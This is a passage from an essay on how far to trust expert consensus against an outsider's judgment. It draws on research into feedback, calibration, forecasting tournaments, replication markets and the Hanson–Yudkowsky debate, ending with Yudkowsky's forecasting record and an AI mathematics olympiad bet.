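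Information prizes would pay for accuracy only after judges had settled the question, and those judges would need to be experts themselves. Hanson was confident that such prizes would sometimes lead to useful research, but he admitted it was an open question whether they would do so more cheaply than other kinds of funding. *Comparing Peer Review And Information Prizes* (1995) sketches a laboratory experiment to compare them with peer review. Hanson agreed with Diamond that the next step was a demonstration market, and he asked anyone who knew of a sympathetic patron to get in touch.

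## Feedback: whether experts find out when they are wrong

An employer can't reward an expert for being right until someone finds out whether she was. Feedback also helps without a reward, because people who see their own mistakes can learn from them. How much they learn depends on what they are judging and how soon they hear the result.

### What experience can teach

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions are often very good. The two psychologists spent several years comparing their views. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't, as they explain in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

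The intuitions that impressed Klein's colleagues included those of nurses in intensive care units for newborns. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

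As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were practically worthless, but he went on feeling just as certain. He and Klein therefore agree that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

They propose two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, with stable links between signs the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those links through long practice with quick and clear feedback. The nurses met both conditions. A share trader gets plenty of feedback but has very little to learn from it, because prices already reflect most of what public information could teach him. A regular environment can still be uncertain.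 A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds are stable enough for practice to improve her play.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he never washed his hands, so he infected the patients and his predictions came true.

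All this concerns intuition, but experts usually reach a consensus through slower argument. Scientists can also run experiments to get feedback sooner. But where experiments are impossible, slow arguments rest on judgments about which considerations matter most, and experts still have to learn to make those judgments.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed researchers' disagreement about experts to the kinds of work they had studied. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, and those who studied thinking at fields such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists,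 psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Shanteau thought experts do better when outcomes are predictable, feedback is good, they have a lot of experience, and what they are judging doesn't change while they look at it.

Financial stakes don't obviously distinguish the two lists. Stockbrokers usually have far more money at stake than soil judges do, although a broker who earns commission gets paid for bad trades too.

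Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. An auditor may judge unpaid bills well and signs of fraud badly. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A layperson should therefore ask whether experts get feedback on the particular question he cares about, since experts can give advice on one task when their profession earned its reputation on another.

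### Weather forecasters and doctors

Weather forecasting is the standard example of good feedback, and researchers usually judge it by calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so that it rains on 60% of the days for which she said 60%. In symbols,

P(rain | her forecast is f) = f

for every f she uses. This looks like Elga's formula for complete deference, but it describes how often it actually rains, where his describes what the listener believes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, a listener who has no other information can safely copy her number.

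In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Same-day forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but lower ones weren't. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspect the cause was the software that forecasters used to adjust the forecasts, which seemed to treat all "dry" probabilities below 30% as nearly the same. A listener who knows about the error can still use the forecast by reading "20%" as "about 5%".

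The channel gave that same-day forecast of 20% nearly 5,000 times in 14 months, so there was plenty of evidence that something was wrong. But its website didn't archive the forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them down every day. Feedback only helps if somebody keeps the predictions and compares them with what happened.

A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. It rained on about 21% of the days in the study, so someone who said "21%" every day would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have distinguished wet days from dry ones. Bickel and Kim also measured skill, which is the percentage by which a forecaster's average squared error is lower than the error from always giving the average. Skill was 36% for same-day forecasts, 16% for three days ahead and about zero for seven. At eight days it was −12%, so people would have done better to use the average than the forecast.

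Doctors' probabilities look much worse than weather forecasters'. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes a comparison from the book *Risk Intelligence*. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time, but when doctors gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% of the patients had it.

Later surveys have found errors in the same direction. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul assessed patients in written cases. Their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer before any test was 10%, when the evidence pointed to 0.2%. For cervical cancer they said 5%, about 500 times too high. In the United States, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* found that senior doctors overestimated the probability of disease,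 as did junior doctors and nurse practitioners.

This may be partly because doctors see only some of the results. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981), in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that doctors relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order one for every patient who had it. The doctors then paid most attention to the symptoms of the cases they had caught, which predicted pneumonia less well than the symptoms of all the cases did.

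Suppose 100 patients at a clinic have pneumonia, and 40 of them have crackling lungs. A doctor who thinks crackling is the main sign X-rays only patients whose lungs crackle. He finds 40 cases, all with crackling, which seems to confirm his belief. The other 60 recover at home or see another doctor, so he never learns that most of the pneumonia patients had no crackling.

This can't explain the gap between 90% and 15%. If a doctor X-rays patients he considers 90% likely to have pneumonia and most of the films are clear, he finds out within hours. A more important reason is probably that doctors seldom write down a probability, so nobody can compare it with the films. They also have reason to be cautious, since missing a pneumonia is worse than taking an unnecessary X-ray, and some may have let that caution inflate their numbers.

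Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, found that the doctors overestimated the chance of pneumonia but gave sensible relative weights to the symptoms. A patient might reasonably trust such a doctor about which of two illnesses is more likely without believing him when he puts the chance of one at 90%.

### Political experts and simple rules

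Political experts can wait years to learn whether they were right, and they often phrase their forecasts too vaguely for anyone to tell. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock got 284 of them to give probabilities for definite events, such as whether a country would break up or a market would grow. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions.

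Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock summarise findings on expert prediction in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone. Experts who drew on many ideas and often said "however" beat random guessing, and sometimes the simple rule. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than guessing. Qualifications and access to secret information made no noticeable difference.

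Comparing experts with random guessers is a little unfair to the experts. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and the possible answers restricted. There were no easy questions, such as whether an economy would grow by a million per cent next year, which an expert would have got right and a random guesser might not. But the simple rule would have got that right too, and Collins thinks the rule is the proper standard for judging experts.

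Experts often lose to simple rules in other fields as well. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts with formulas. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. One reason is that people are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg worked out a formula to imitate the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. The clinicians evidently knew something about which signs mattered, but they applied it differently from one patient to the next.

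Kahneman and Klein think the political experts failed because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. They point out that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. Tetlock's study can't prove this explanation, because his experts had little reason to try hard. He had promised them anonymity, and there was no contest with public winners and losers. The experts might have done badly because the questions were impossible, they were careless, or they had never had enough feedback to improve.

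### What the scored tournaments showed

A forecasting tournament that American intelligence officials sponsored, beginning in 2011, made some of these explanations easier to separate. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions about topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and leaders losing office. The organisers scored every forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, the measure used earlier for Adam and Beatrice's oak tree.

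The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won the forecasting tournament. Its best method of combining their forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. That method beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues credit about 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them to avoid common biases, and having them work in teams or markets, and another 35% to better statistical methods.

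The statistics mostly consisted of moving the average forecast away from 50%. Suppose five forecasters start from even odds, each has a different piece of evidence, and each says 70%. Their average is 70%, but their combined evidence gives odds of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is nearly 99%. Real forecasters share much of their evidence, so the project's statisticians couldn't move the average nearly that far.

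Each year the project also put its best 2% of forecasters into teams of their own and called them superforecasters. The superforecasters improved, though some experts the project consulted had expected them to fall back towards the average, as they would have if they had merely been lucky. In their second year they beat the accuracy targets the sponsors had set for the fourth. The project's forecasters in general were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters.

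So political forecasting is possible, at least at short range. But according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally concerned events more than a month and less than a year away. People now cite superforecasters on events decades away, including the risk from advanced AI, though nobody has tested them in this way at that range. Good habits of thought may help at longer range, but skill at predicting rain disappears by a week ahead, and nobody knows how quickly skill at predicting politics declines.

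An expert who makes long-range forecasts would take a long time to find out that she is overconfident. Suppose events that she calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time. After ten such forecasts, there is a 17% chance that at least eight have come true, so she may see nothing wrong. After a hundred, the chance that at least eighty have come true is below one in ten thousand, so her error would be plain. A weather forecaster might have a hundred results within a year, but someone who makes one ten-year forecast every year would wait 109 years for the hundredth result.

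The tournament supports the lone amateur less than it may appear to. The 86.2% figure is for a method that combined many people's forecasts, not for any single volunteer. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of similar contests, at first credited one of its findings to superforecasters and later changed this to the project's best method of combining forecasts. The superforecasters were also selected through a long series of scored predictions. An outsider without such a record has no reason to assume that he belongs to the top 2%.

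### Fields where only an expert can recognise an expert

Tetlock could score his experts because events eventually settled the questions, but in some fields nothing ever settles them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses such fields in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. He calls a subject a cognitive island if people need expertise to tell who the experts are.

Nguyen's islands are fields that have neither a test that a beginner can use nor a link to another field that has one. He counts moral and aesthetic judgment as likely examples. Car repair isn't an island, because anyone can see whether the car starts. Theoretical physics isn't one either, because although few people can follow the equations, it is linked to engineering, and anyone can see whether the engineers' machines work.

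On an island, a beginner can get steadily worse while feeling that he is improving. Suppose he wants to learn to judge poetry and chooses the teacher whose judgment seems best to him. If his taste is poor, he is likely to choose a poor teacher, who will make it worse, and he will then use that taste to choose the next teacher. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber.

A whole profession can do the same thing. Imagine two schools of dream interpretation that contradict each other about almost everything. Each trains its own students, gives diplomas to those who have absorbed its doctrine, and runs a journal in which its graduates review one another's papers. Each has the outward signs of a science, and its members agree almost perfectly. At most one school can be right where they contradict each other, but an outsider couldn't tell which from the diplomas or the consensus, because both schools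 have them. If a school is as likely to pass students who misread dreams as students who read them correctly, its diploma has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence of skill.

Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers who admire experts usually find them by asking the experts' colleagues. This works for fire commanders because their colleagues see how fires spread and can judge whether a particular commander would have contained one better. Dream interpreters could name their best colleague just as readily, but they have no comparable outcomes to check their opinions against.

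An outsider who notices all this is right to doubt the diplomas, but no event will ever show that his own theory of dreams is wrong either. He probably believes it because it sounds reasonable to him, which is also why the members of the schools believe theirs. Suppose five outsiders reject both schools, and each has a theory that contradicts the other four. At most one of them is right, so their confidence should average no more than 20%, however convincing each finds his own argument.

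Nguyen thinks that people have some ways of finding good experts on an island, but that these are too weak to keep them safe from the trap. He doesn't conclude that expert advice there is worthless. The lack of a test is therefore a reason for both the experts and the outsider to be less confident.

### Which condition does the work

Ownership, incentive and feedback are all matters of degree, so any summary of them is rough. The reliability of central banks is also hard to judge, because economists still disagree about how much the Bank of Japan achieved after 2013.

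| | Ownership | Incentive for accuracy | Feedback | Observed reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term share prices | None, but anyone can trade | Strong, in money | Fast, though noisy | Prices are very hard to beat |
| Weather forecasting | Clear | Moderate | Daily and clear | Good for a few days, none after about a week |
| Mathematics | None for most problems | Mostly reputation, little money | Others can check each step | Very high for proofs that others have checked |
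| Central banking | Clear | Weak or distorted | Slow and hard to interpret | Mixed and disputed |
| Long-range political forecasting | None | Weak | Late, sparse and often vague | Little better than guessing |

Feedback best separates the reliable cases from the others, since it is good in the three most reliable cases and poor in the other two. Ownership doesn't separate them, because weather services and central banks both own their questions, and nobody owns share prices or most open problems in mathematics. Strong financial incentives don't either, because they exist only for share prices.

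Even so, feedback isn't enough. The Weather Channel could check its nine-day forecasts as often as its same-day ones, yet the nine-day forecasts were still worse than always forecasting the average chance of rain, 21%. When it forecast anything from 0% to 60% nine days ahead, it actually rained between 12% and 32% of the time. There was very little to learn, so more feedback could mainly have taught the channel to stay close to the average. The three conditions omit Kahneman and Klein's requirement of a regular environment, which may account for much of the difference between weather and politics.

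Feedback can also improve a group's judgment when its members have learned little individually, as it does with share prices. Stockbrokers are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Moore, a researcher on the Good Judgment Project, describes a study in which finance chiefs of American companies gave ranges for the return on the S&P 500 that should have contained the result 80% of the time. Their ranges contained it less than a third of the time. Yet a large company's share price is still hard to improve on as an estimate of its value, because traders who are usually right gain more influence over the price.

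Mathematics is the hardest case for the strong reading of the argument, that people should defer only where experts are rewarded for being right. In 2002 and 2003 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted online a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. He never submitted it to a journal, and he later turned down a $1 million prize. Other mathematicians spent several years checking the proof and found it correct. They didn't need to know his motives, because they could test whether each step was valid.

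Mathematics is a counterexample to the strong reading if only money counts as a reward. A defender can point out that reputation is a reward too, that mathematicians lose theirs by publishing false proofs, and that the people who checked Perelman's proof may well have wanted the credit. But mathematicians gain reputation by being right because their colleagues can find their mistakes. Political commentators also want a good reputation, and can keep one after years of bad forecasts. So if reputation counts as a reward, the strong reading relies on feedback to make reputation depend on being right.

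Rewards still affect whether anyone looks for mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Although the proof was open to inspection, eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

Mathematicians are also less reliable about what they haven't proved. In 1769 Leonhard Euler, the greatest mathematician of his day, guessed that four fifth powers could never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that

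27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can confirm this with a calculator, so here even an outsider could know that Euler was wrong. But the outsider would know it by checking the sum, and could have learned nothing about it from how mathematicians are paid.

Step 2 of the argument therefore needs another change, besides allowing open competition to replace an owner. It should include the conditions under which experts become reliable, which are that the subject is regular enough to learn and somebody can find their mistakes. Owners and rewards help mainly by giving people a reason to look for and correct those mistakes.

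## From doubting the experts to trusting an outsider

Suppose an outsider has good reason to think that nobody catches the experts' mistakes on some question, so their agreement is weak evidence. Steps 5 and 6 of the argument are that he can do at least as well as they can, and that he may therefore rely on his own judgment. But he has only learned something about the experts, and to decide whom to trust, he has to compare their reliability with his own.

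Take questions with two possible answers. Let e be the share that the experts get right and a the share that the outsider gets right, and suppose their errors are independent. Whenever they disagree, the chance that the outsider is the one who is right is

a(1 − e) / [a(1 − e) + e(1 − a)]

| Experts right | Outsider right | Outsider's chance of being right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 21% |
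| 75% | 70% | 44% |
| 75% | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | 70% | 61% |

An outsider who is right 70% of the time may reasonably feel that he has good judgment. But if the experts are right 90% of the time, he loses about four out of five of his disagreements with them. If he then discovers a flaw that lowers the experts' accuracy to 75%, his chance of being right in a disagreement roughly doubles, but he should still bet on them. However bad the experts are, his chance passes 50% only if he is right more often than they are.

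### What a debunker has to show

Lewis thinks that anyone who debunks a group of experts has to answer the question "How are you better?", and he gives four reasons why debunkers often can't.

Experts may still deserve more trust than an outsider, even if their field doesn't reward correct answers. Suppose economists have a poor record of prediction. If an outsider's record is no better, the economists still know more about the economy.

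If political bias distorts the work of professional economists, it may also distort the judgment of amateurs, who have political views too. A bias that lowers the experts' accuracy from 90% to 75% may also lower the outsider's from 70% to 60%. He would then have a one in three chance of being right when they disagree.

Bad incentives seldom make experts' answers completely unrelated to the truth. A drug company wants evidence that its product works, and that is easier to get if it does work. Even weakly informative answers can outweigh an outsider's evidence, as the earlier example of the toxicologists shows. When only a fifth of them report their evidence, ten "safe" verdicts still have a likelihood ratio of 2.4 in favor of safety. If an outsider's own evidence is right 60% of the time and points to danger, it has a ratio of 1.5 in favor of danger. Starting from even odds, he should still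 think the additive 62% likely to be safe.

Finally, even if the experts are no better than the outsider, another group may be. Lewis imagines somebody who shows that professional philosophers are hopeless on consciousness. The people to consult may then be intelligent non-academics who think about it a lot, and if they don't share his confidence, he should be less confident.

Lewis also points out that most cranks have a story about why the establishment ignores them. He is particularly suspicious of a story so general that it leaves the person telling it with no equals.

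His claim about incentives is the easiest of these to dispute. In the model of experts who want to look accurate, every toxicologist sometimes repeats what the public already believes, and their consensus is then uninformative. But the outsider must then rely on his prior and whatever evidence he has, and he still needs to know how good that evidence is.

Nobody rewards the outsider for being right either. He has no mandate to answer, loses little if he is wrong and gets no more feedback than the experts do. If he thinks people are reliable only when they have a mandate, a penalty for error and good feedback, he should distrust himself for the same reason he distrusts the experts. He can reply that he is free to say what he likes because he has no contract to protect. That makes him more candid, which only helps if his evidence is good. He may also be rewarded for disagreeing, since a blog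 post that overturns a consensus often attracts more readers than one that confirms it.

The outsider is better placed than the experts on questions where he meets the three conditions and they don't, which are mostly questions about his own life.

### Hanson's objection

In *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), his review of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Hanson agrees with Yudkowsky that people can often beat official advice in their own affairs. For example, officials sometimes choose which highway exit to signpost in order to please residents who want less traffic, so a driver with a map can find a better route. Hanson also thinks official advisers recommend too much medical treatment, education and active investment, because they are trying to impress and help one another more than their clients.

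The driver is choosing his own route home, wants to get it right and finds out within the hour whether he did. Hanson's other examples are weaker in this respect. For example, someone who ignores advice to get a degree will never learn what he would have earned with one.

Hanson objects that none of this helps an outsider choose between experts who disagree. If institutions distort official advice in a predictable way, reasonable people can all make the same correction and still agree. To pick the right side in a dispute, the outsider has to be better than the disputing experts, not just the general public, at judging evidence and at judging how far to trust himself. Hanson therefore considers the book two separate books and recommends the one about institutions.

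He does look for a connection between them. High-status experts may deny that their institutions are broken, and other people may not dare to contradict them. People willing to be cynical would then be right more often. But this would favour low-status experts over high-status ones, and Yudkowsky often sides with the high-status ones.

Hanson's best guess is that Yudkowsky thinks he and his associates care more about the truth than other people do. Hanson calls this "a familiar story", because people on every side of every dispute tell it about themselves. Some of them must be right, but feeling sincere doesn't show which ones are.

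Yudkowsky also notices that an outsider's advantage should disappear once the outsider has to work through institutions. He nevertheless expects the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the small research organisation he helped to found, to do better than universities at certain technical problems. His reason, in *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), a later chapter of the book, is that individual donors fund MIRI, so its staff needn't compete to publish in journals. This removes one bad incentive but doesn't supply a good one, as donors may find it just as hard as journal editors to tell whether the research is right.

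### Training in judgment

Yudkowsky says he is better partly because he has practised. He learned Bayes's rule, which multiplies odds by likelihood ratios, and trained himself to drop beliefs he had invested a lot in. In an essay that Hanson quotes, he points out that around 10% of undergraduates don't show the bias being tested in a given laboratory experiment. He thinks that with effort he can be as free of overconfidence as that top tenth.

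Avoiding a single bias seems achievable, but students who avoid one bias may not avoid the next. Hanson complains that Yudkowsky gives no evidence that knowing about Bayes's rule or biases makes people more accurate in real disputes, let alone accurate enough to overrule specialists.

Oliver Habryka, who works on the design of online discussion platforms, discussed this publicly with Lewis in 2018. He argued that a small set of reasoning skills carries over from one subject to another. He said he would be torn between trusting an average physicist and trusting a superforecaster who had spent a week on whether cold fusion is possible. He also pointed out that a few mathematical tools, which were a small part of a seventeenth-century university education, were later used to solve problems in one field after another.

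Lewis doubted that anyone could draw such a lesson from the history of science. He expected most subjects to be more like chess and Go, where much of the knowledge needed for one game is useless in the other. As he understood the research, people who learn about cognitive biases don't clearly get better at their jobs. He also reminded the audience that most of them weren't superforecasters. He was happy to defer to superforecasters if they had a better record than intelligence analysts, but he didn't think that gave his listeners a reason to rely on themselves.

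The Good Judgment Project's results support Habryka a little, since training made its volunteers somewhat more accurate. But the volunteers were answering short-range questions that somebody scored.

### Choosing between experts

Yudkowsky usually doesn't claim to have worked anything out for himself. He says in *Living in an Inadequate World* that identifying the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than contributing something new, just as picking the likely winner of a fifty-kilometre race between four runners is much easier than winning it. Before he sided with Sumner on the Bank of Japan, he followed the arguments as well as he could and watched for a while to see whose near-term predictions came true.

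Unlike a race, a dispute between economists may have no finishing line and no visible leader. Lewis discusses someone who becomes confident in one school of macroeconomics after many months of careful study. Hearing that a stranger had done the same reading and joined the same school would hardly change that person's mind about which school was right, because experts who have studied the subject for years are still divided. Lewis thinks the person should give his own conclusion no more weight than the stranger's.

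Near-term predictions can supply the missing test of which expert is more accurate. Suppose two economists each give probabilities for ten separate events, and each time one gives 70% to what actually happens and the other gives 50%. The evidence then favours the first economist's model by (0.7/0.5)¹⁰, or about 29 to 1. A layperson can do that calculation without understanding either model. But economists seldom publish such lists, and the one who is better at predicting next year's inflation isn't necessarily right about what the central bank should do.

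Yudkowsky was more willing to act on Sumner's economics than Sumner himself was. Lewis quotes Sumner as writing that economists like him should search for the truth independently of the consensus, but that if anyone made them dictator, "we should implement the consensus view of optimal policy, not our own". Sumner saw no objective reason to favour his view over Paul Krugman's.

### Testing an idea at home

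An outsider who can test an idea doesn't have to settle whether he reasons better than the experts. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky gives two examples from his own experience with doctors. When his girlfriend had a headache and saw lopsided blobs of colour, he feared a stroke and couldn't understand why the emergency room was so calm, but she was having her first migraine. Another time, a dermatologist diagnosed his dandruff as eczema and prescribed a steroid cream, which didn't cure it. Eight years later he read online that a fungus often causes dandruff. He ordered an antifungal shampoo from Thailand that was stronger than any he could find in American shops, and the problem more or less went away.

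A reader of the chapter defended the dermatologist. Doctors often treat the most likely cause first and rely on the patient to come back if that fails. By the time Yudkowsky searched the internet, he knew the cream hadn't worked, which was valuable information the doctor never got.

He may also have been wrong about why the shampoo worked. He blamed the fungus Candida, but dermatologists usually link dandruff to a different fungus, Malassezia, which the same drug kills. Although his test was good evidence that the shampoo worked, it was almost no evidence for the theory that led him to try it.

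His experiment with bright light had the same strengths and limits. He tried it after a light box had failed to relieve his wife's winter depression. The couple lived with the problem and badly wanted it solved, and within one winter they could see whether she felt better. For deciding whether to leave the bulbs up, they arguably met all three conditions better than the medical profession did. But a trial on one patient who knows what treatment she is getting can't show how well it works for other people.

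*100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen et al., 2022), a randomised trial inspired by the book, compared bright rooms with light boxes over four weeks. Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. All 62 patients were still available at the end, and none reported a significant adverse effect.

A trial of that size can't detect small differences. If the groups were about equal, chance could easily hide an advantage of up to half a standard deviation, which would matter to patients. Within the bright-room group, people with brighter rooms tended to improve more, so Sandkühler and colleagues think even more light would probably help. But they describe that analysis as exploratory, and the people it compares weren't assigned to different brightnesses.

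The comparison group also helps readers weigh personal reports. In a comment on *Preprint is out! 100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, the announcement of the trial, one participant wrote that he hadn't felt depressed on any day when he used the bright lights correctly. Before that, he had been depressed two or three times a week, even though he hiked for three hours a day in direct sunlight. Bright rooms may have worked remarkably well for him, but on average the people with light boxes did about as well as those with bright rooms, which a reader couldn't learn from his comment alone.

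Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025) take the idea further in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, which describes a planned study of lamps with a curved reflector that light a whole room with parallel rays, as the sun does. Eight years after his book came out, it was still unclear whether brighter rooms worked better than the standard treatment.

He also reports a failure. In 2014 he spent several weeks researching a meal-replacement drink and months adjusting the recipe. He believed it was better than the products on sale, but it didn't help him keep his weight down.

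### Predicting which findings will replicate

Psychologists have tested on a larger scale whether people can tell when a published result is wrong. Researchers repeated well-known experiments, usually with more participants, and other people predicted which findings would hold up.

In *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) gave psychology researchers money to trade on whether published findings would replicate. Fewer than fifty people traded in each of two rounds. The final prices were on the right side of 50% for 29 of 41 findings, or 71%, while a survey of the traders beforehand was right for 58%. Only 16 of the findings replicated, so someone who predicted that all 41 would fail would have been right 61% of the time.

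The cynic would have done much worse on the next set. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from those two journals, and 13 of them replicated. A market with 206 traders predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly, and the cynic would have predicted 8. Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Replicability*, pooled these two projects with two others and found that the markets had predicted correctly for 73% of 103 findings.

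These forecasters were mostly insiders, researchers in psychology and related fields, who made money when their forecasts matched the results of the replications. Their success is a point in Hanson's favour, because it suggests that researchers have doubts about one another's work that don't show up in the journals, but it is little evidence of how well amateurs would do.

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) showed short descriptions of 27 findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology, who staked nothing on their answers. The laypeople were right 59% of the time, or 67% if they also learned how strong the original evidence was. These are averages for individuals, so it wouldn't be fair to compare them directly with a market price, which combines many people's opinions.

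Experience doesn't always help much. In *Predicting the Replicability of Social and Behavioural Science Claims in COVID-19 Preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2024) had groups of experienced people and groups of beginners discuss claims from early research on the pandemic. When researchers tried to replicate 29 of the claims, the experienced groups turned out to have judged 61% of them correctly and the beginners 69%, a difference of roughly two claims that could easily be chance.

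So an outsider who finds a published result implausible is right somewhat more often than not. If he is right 59% of the time about true and false findings alike, his hunch has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, well below that of one honest toxicologist's verdict. He also has an easier task than someone who wants to replace the experts' answer, since he may correctly guess that holding a warm cup doesn't make people friendlier without knowing what does.

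### Rare successes and Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky doesn't expect outsiders to win often. *Living in an Inadequate World* estimates that a person who puts in years of work will substantially improve on civilisation's knowledge between zero and two times in a lifetime. An outsider might also, about once a year, combine other people's neglected ideas into a better answer for personal use than the best one available. A few people make as many as about ten major improvements, and Yudkowsky considers anyone who claims many more a crackpot. He compares the outsider to a computer security specialist, who may find one weak line of code in a large system but can't promise to break twenty lines somebody else has picked.

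Lewis has a similar impression of successful contrarians but draws a different lesson. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but still usually fail. Suppose an odd claim has a 2% chance of being true if it comes from most people and a 20% chance if it comes from a certain contrarian. The contrarian's claim is then well worth investigating, but it is still probably false. Lewis thinks the contrarian should take the same view of it.

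Rare successes also make it hard to establish a record. Suppose an outsider has the skill to win 60% of his disagreements with experts. To have even a 50% chance of ruling out luck by the usual statistical standard, he would need about 70 settled disagreements, which would take about 70 years at one a year.

Readers have the same difficulty in deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) reviewed Yudkowsky's past predictions about technology and called the record fairly mixed at best. Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction. He also expected his own team to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) before 2010, and he was confident that AI would advance in a sudden jump, in one place, without much computing power. Garfinkel thought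 that Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention, but that his probabilities deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

One critic replied that anyone who does original work will make mistakes, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a big claim. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would still defer to the general direction of his views more than to almost anyone else's, because so many people had later moved towards them.

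Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. The first person to take an idea seriously may be attached to it, and may have been early only because he was too confident. That seems right, and it matters here because an outsider usually becomes known for being early. The critic's point may be more useful for deciding what to read, but Garfinkel's is more important for judging whether a risk is 5% or 99%.

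Garfinkel also admitted weaknesses in his post. He had used the first examples that came to mind and called them cherry-picked, without explaining how he chose them. He also hadn't done much to defend his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's views should get. If two forecasters each make 40 bold predictions, and one gets 20% right and the other 60%, they have 32 and 16 failures, so a critic could easily list three embarrassing ones for either. An admirer could just as easily list three successes, and Yudkowsky chose the examples in *Inadequate Equilibria* himself.

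Probabilities stated in advance are better evidence. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts of whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

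This result has a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano thought it reasonable to give it even less weight, since neither of them had considered the question very carefully. Both had thought a gold medal unlikely, while a play-money market stood at 40% even after a reader had bet it down from 58%. The outcome also depended partly on luck. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was far beyond any of them.

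### Investigating, testing and believing

Someone who thinks the experts' agreement is weak evidence might feel entitled to look into the question, try something out, or believe the experts are wrong. He needs a much better reason to believe they are wrong than to do either of the others.

To investigate, he needs only a large enough chance of finding something to justify the time. If there is a 5% chance that fifty hours of reading will save him two thousand hours of work, he should do the reading, even though it will probably come to nothing. Lewis supports this because if everyone deferred, nobody would discover the experts' mistakes. But he asks people to search the literature and talk to a specialist before announcing a discovery. When he thinks he has a new idea in philosophy, he usually suspects that he has misunderstood something or that somebody has already published it.

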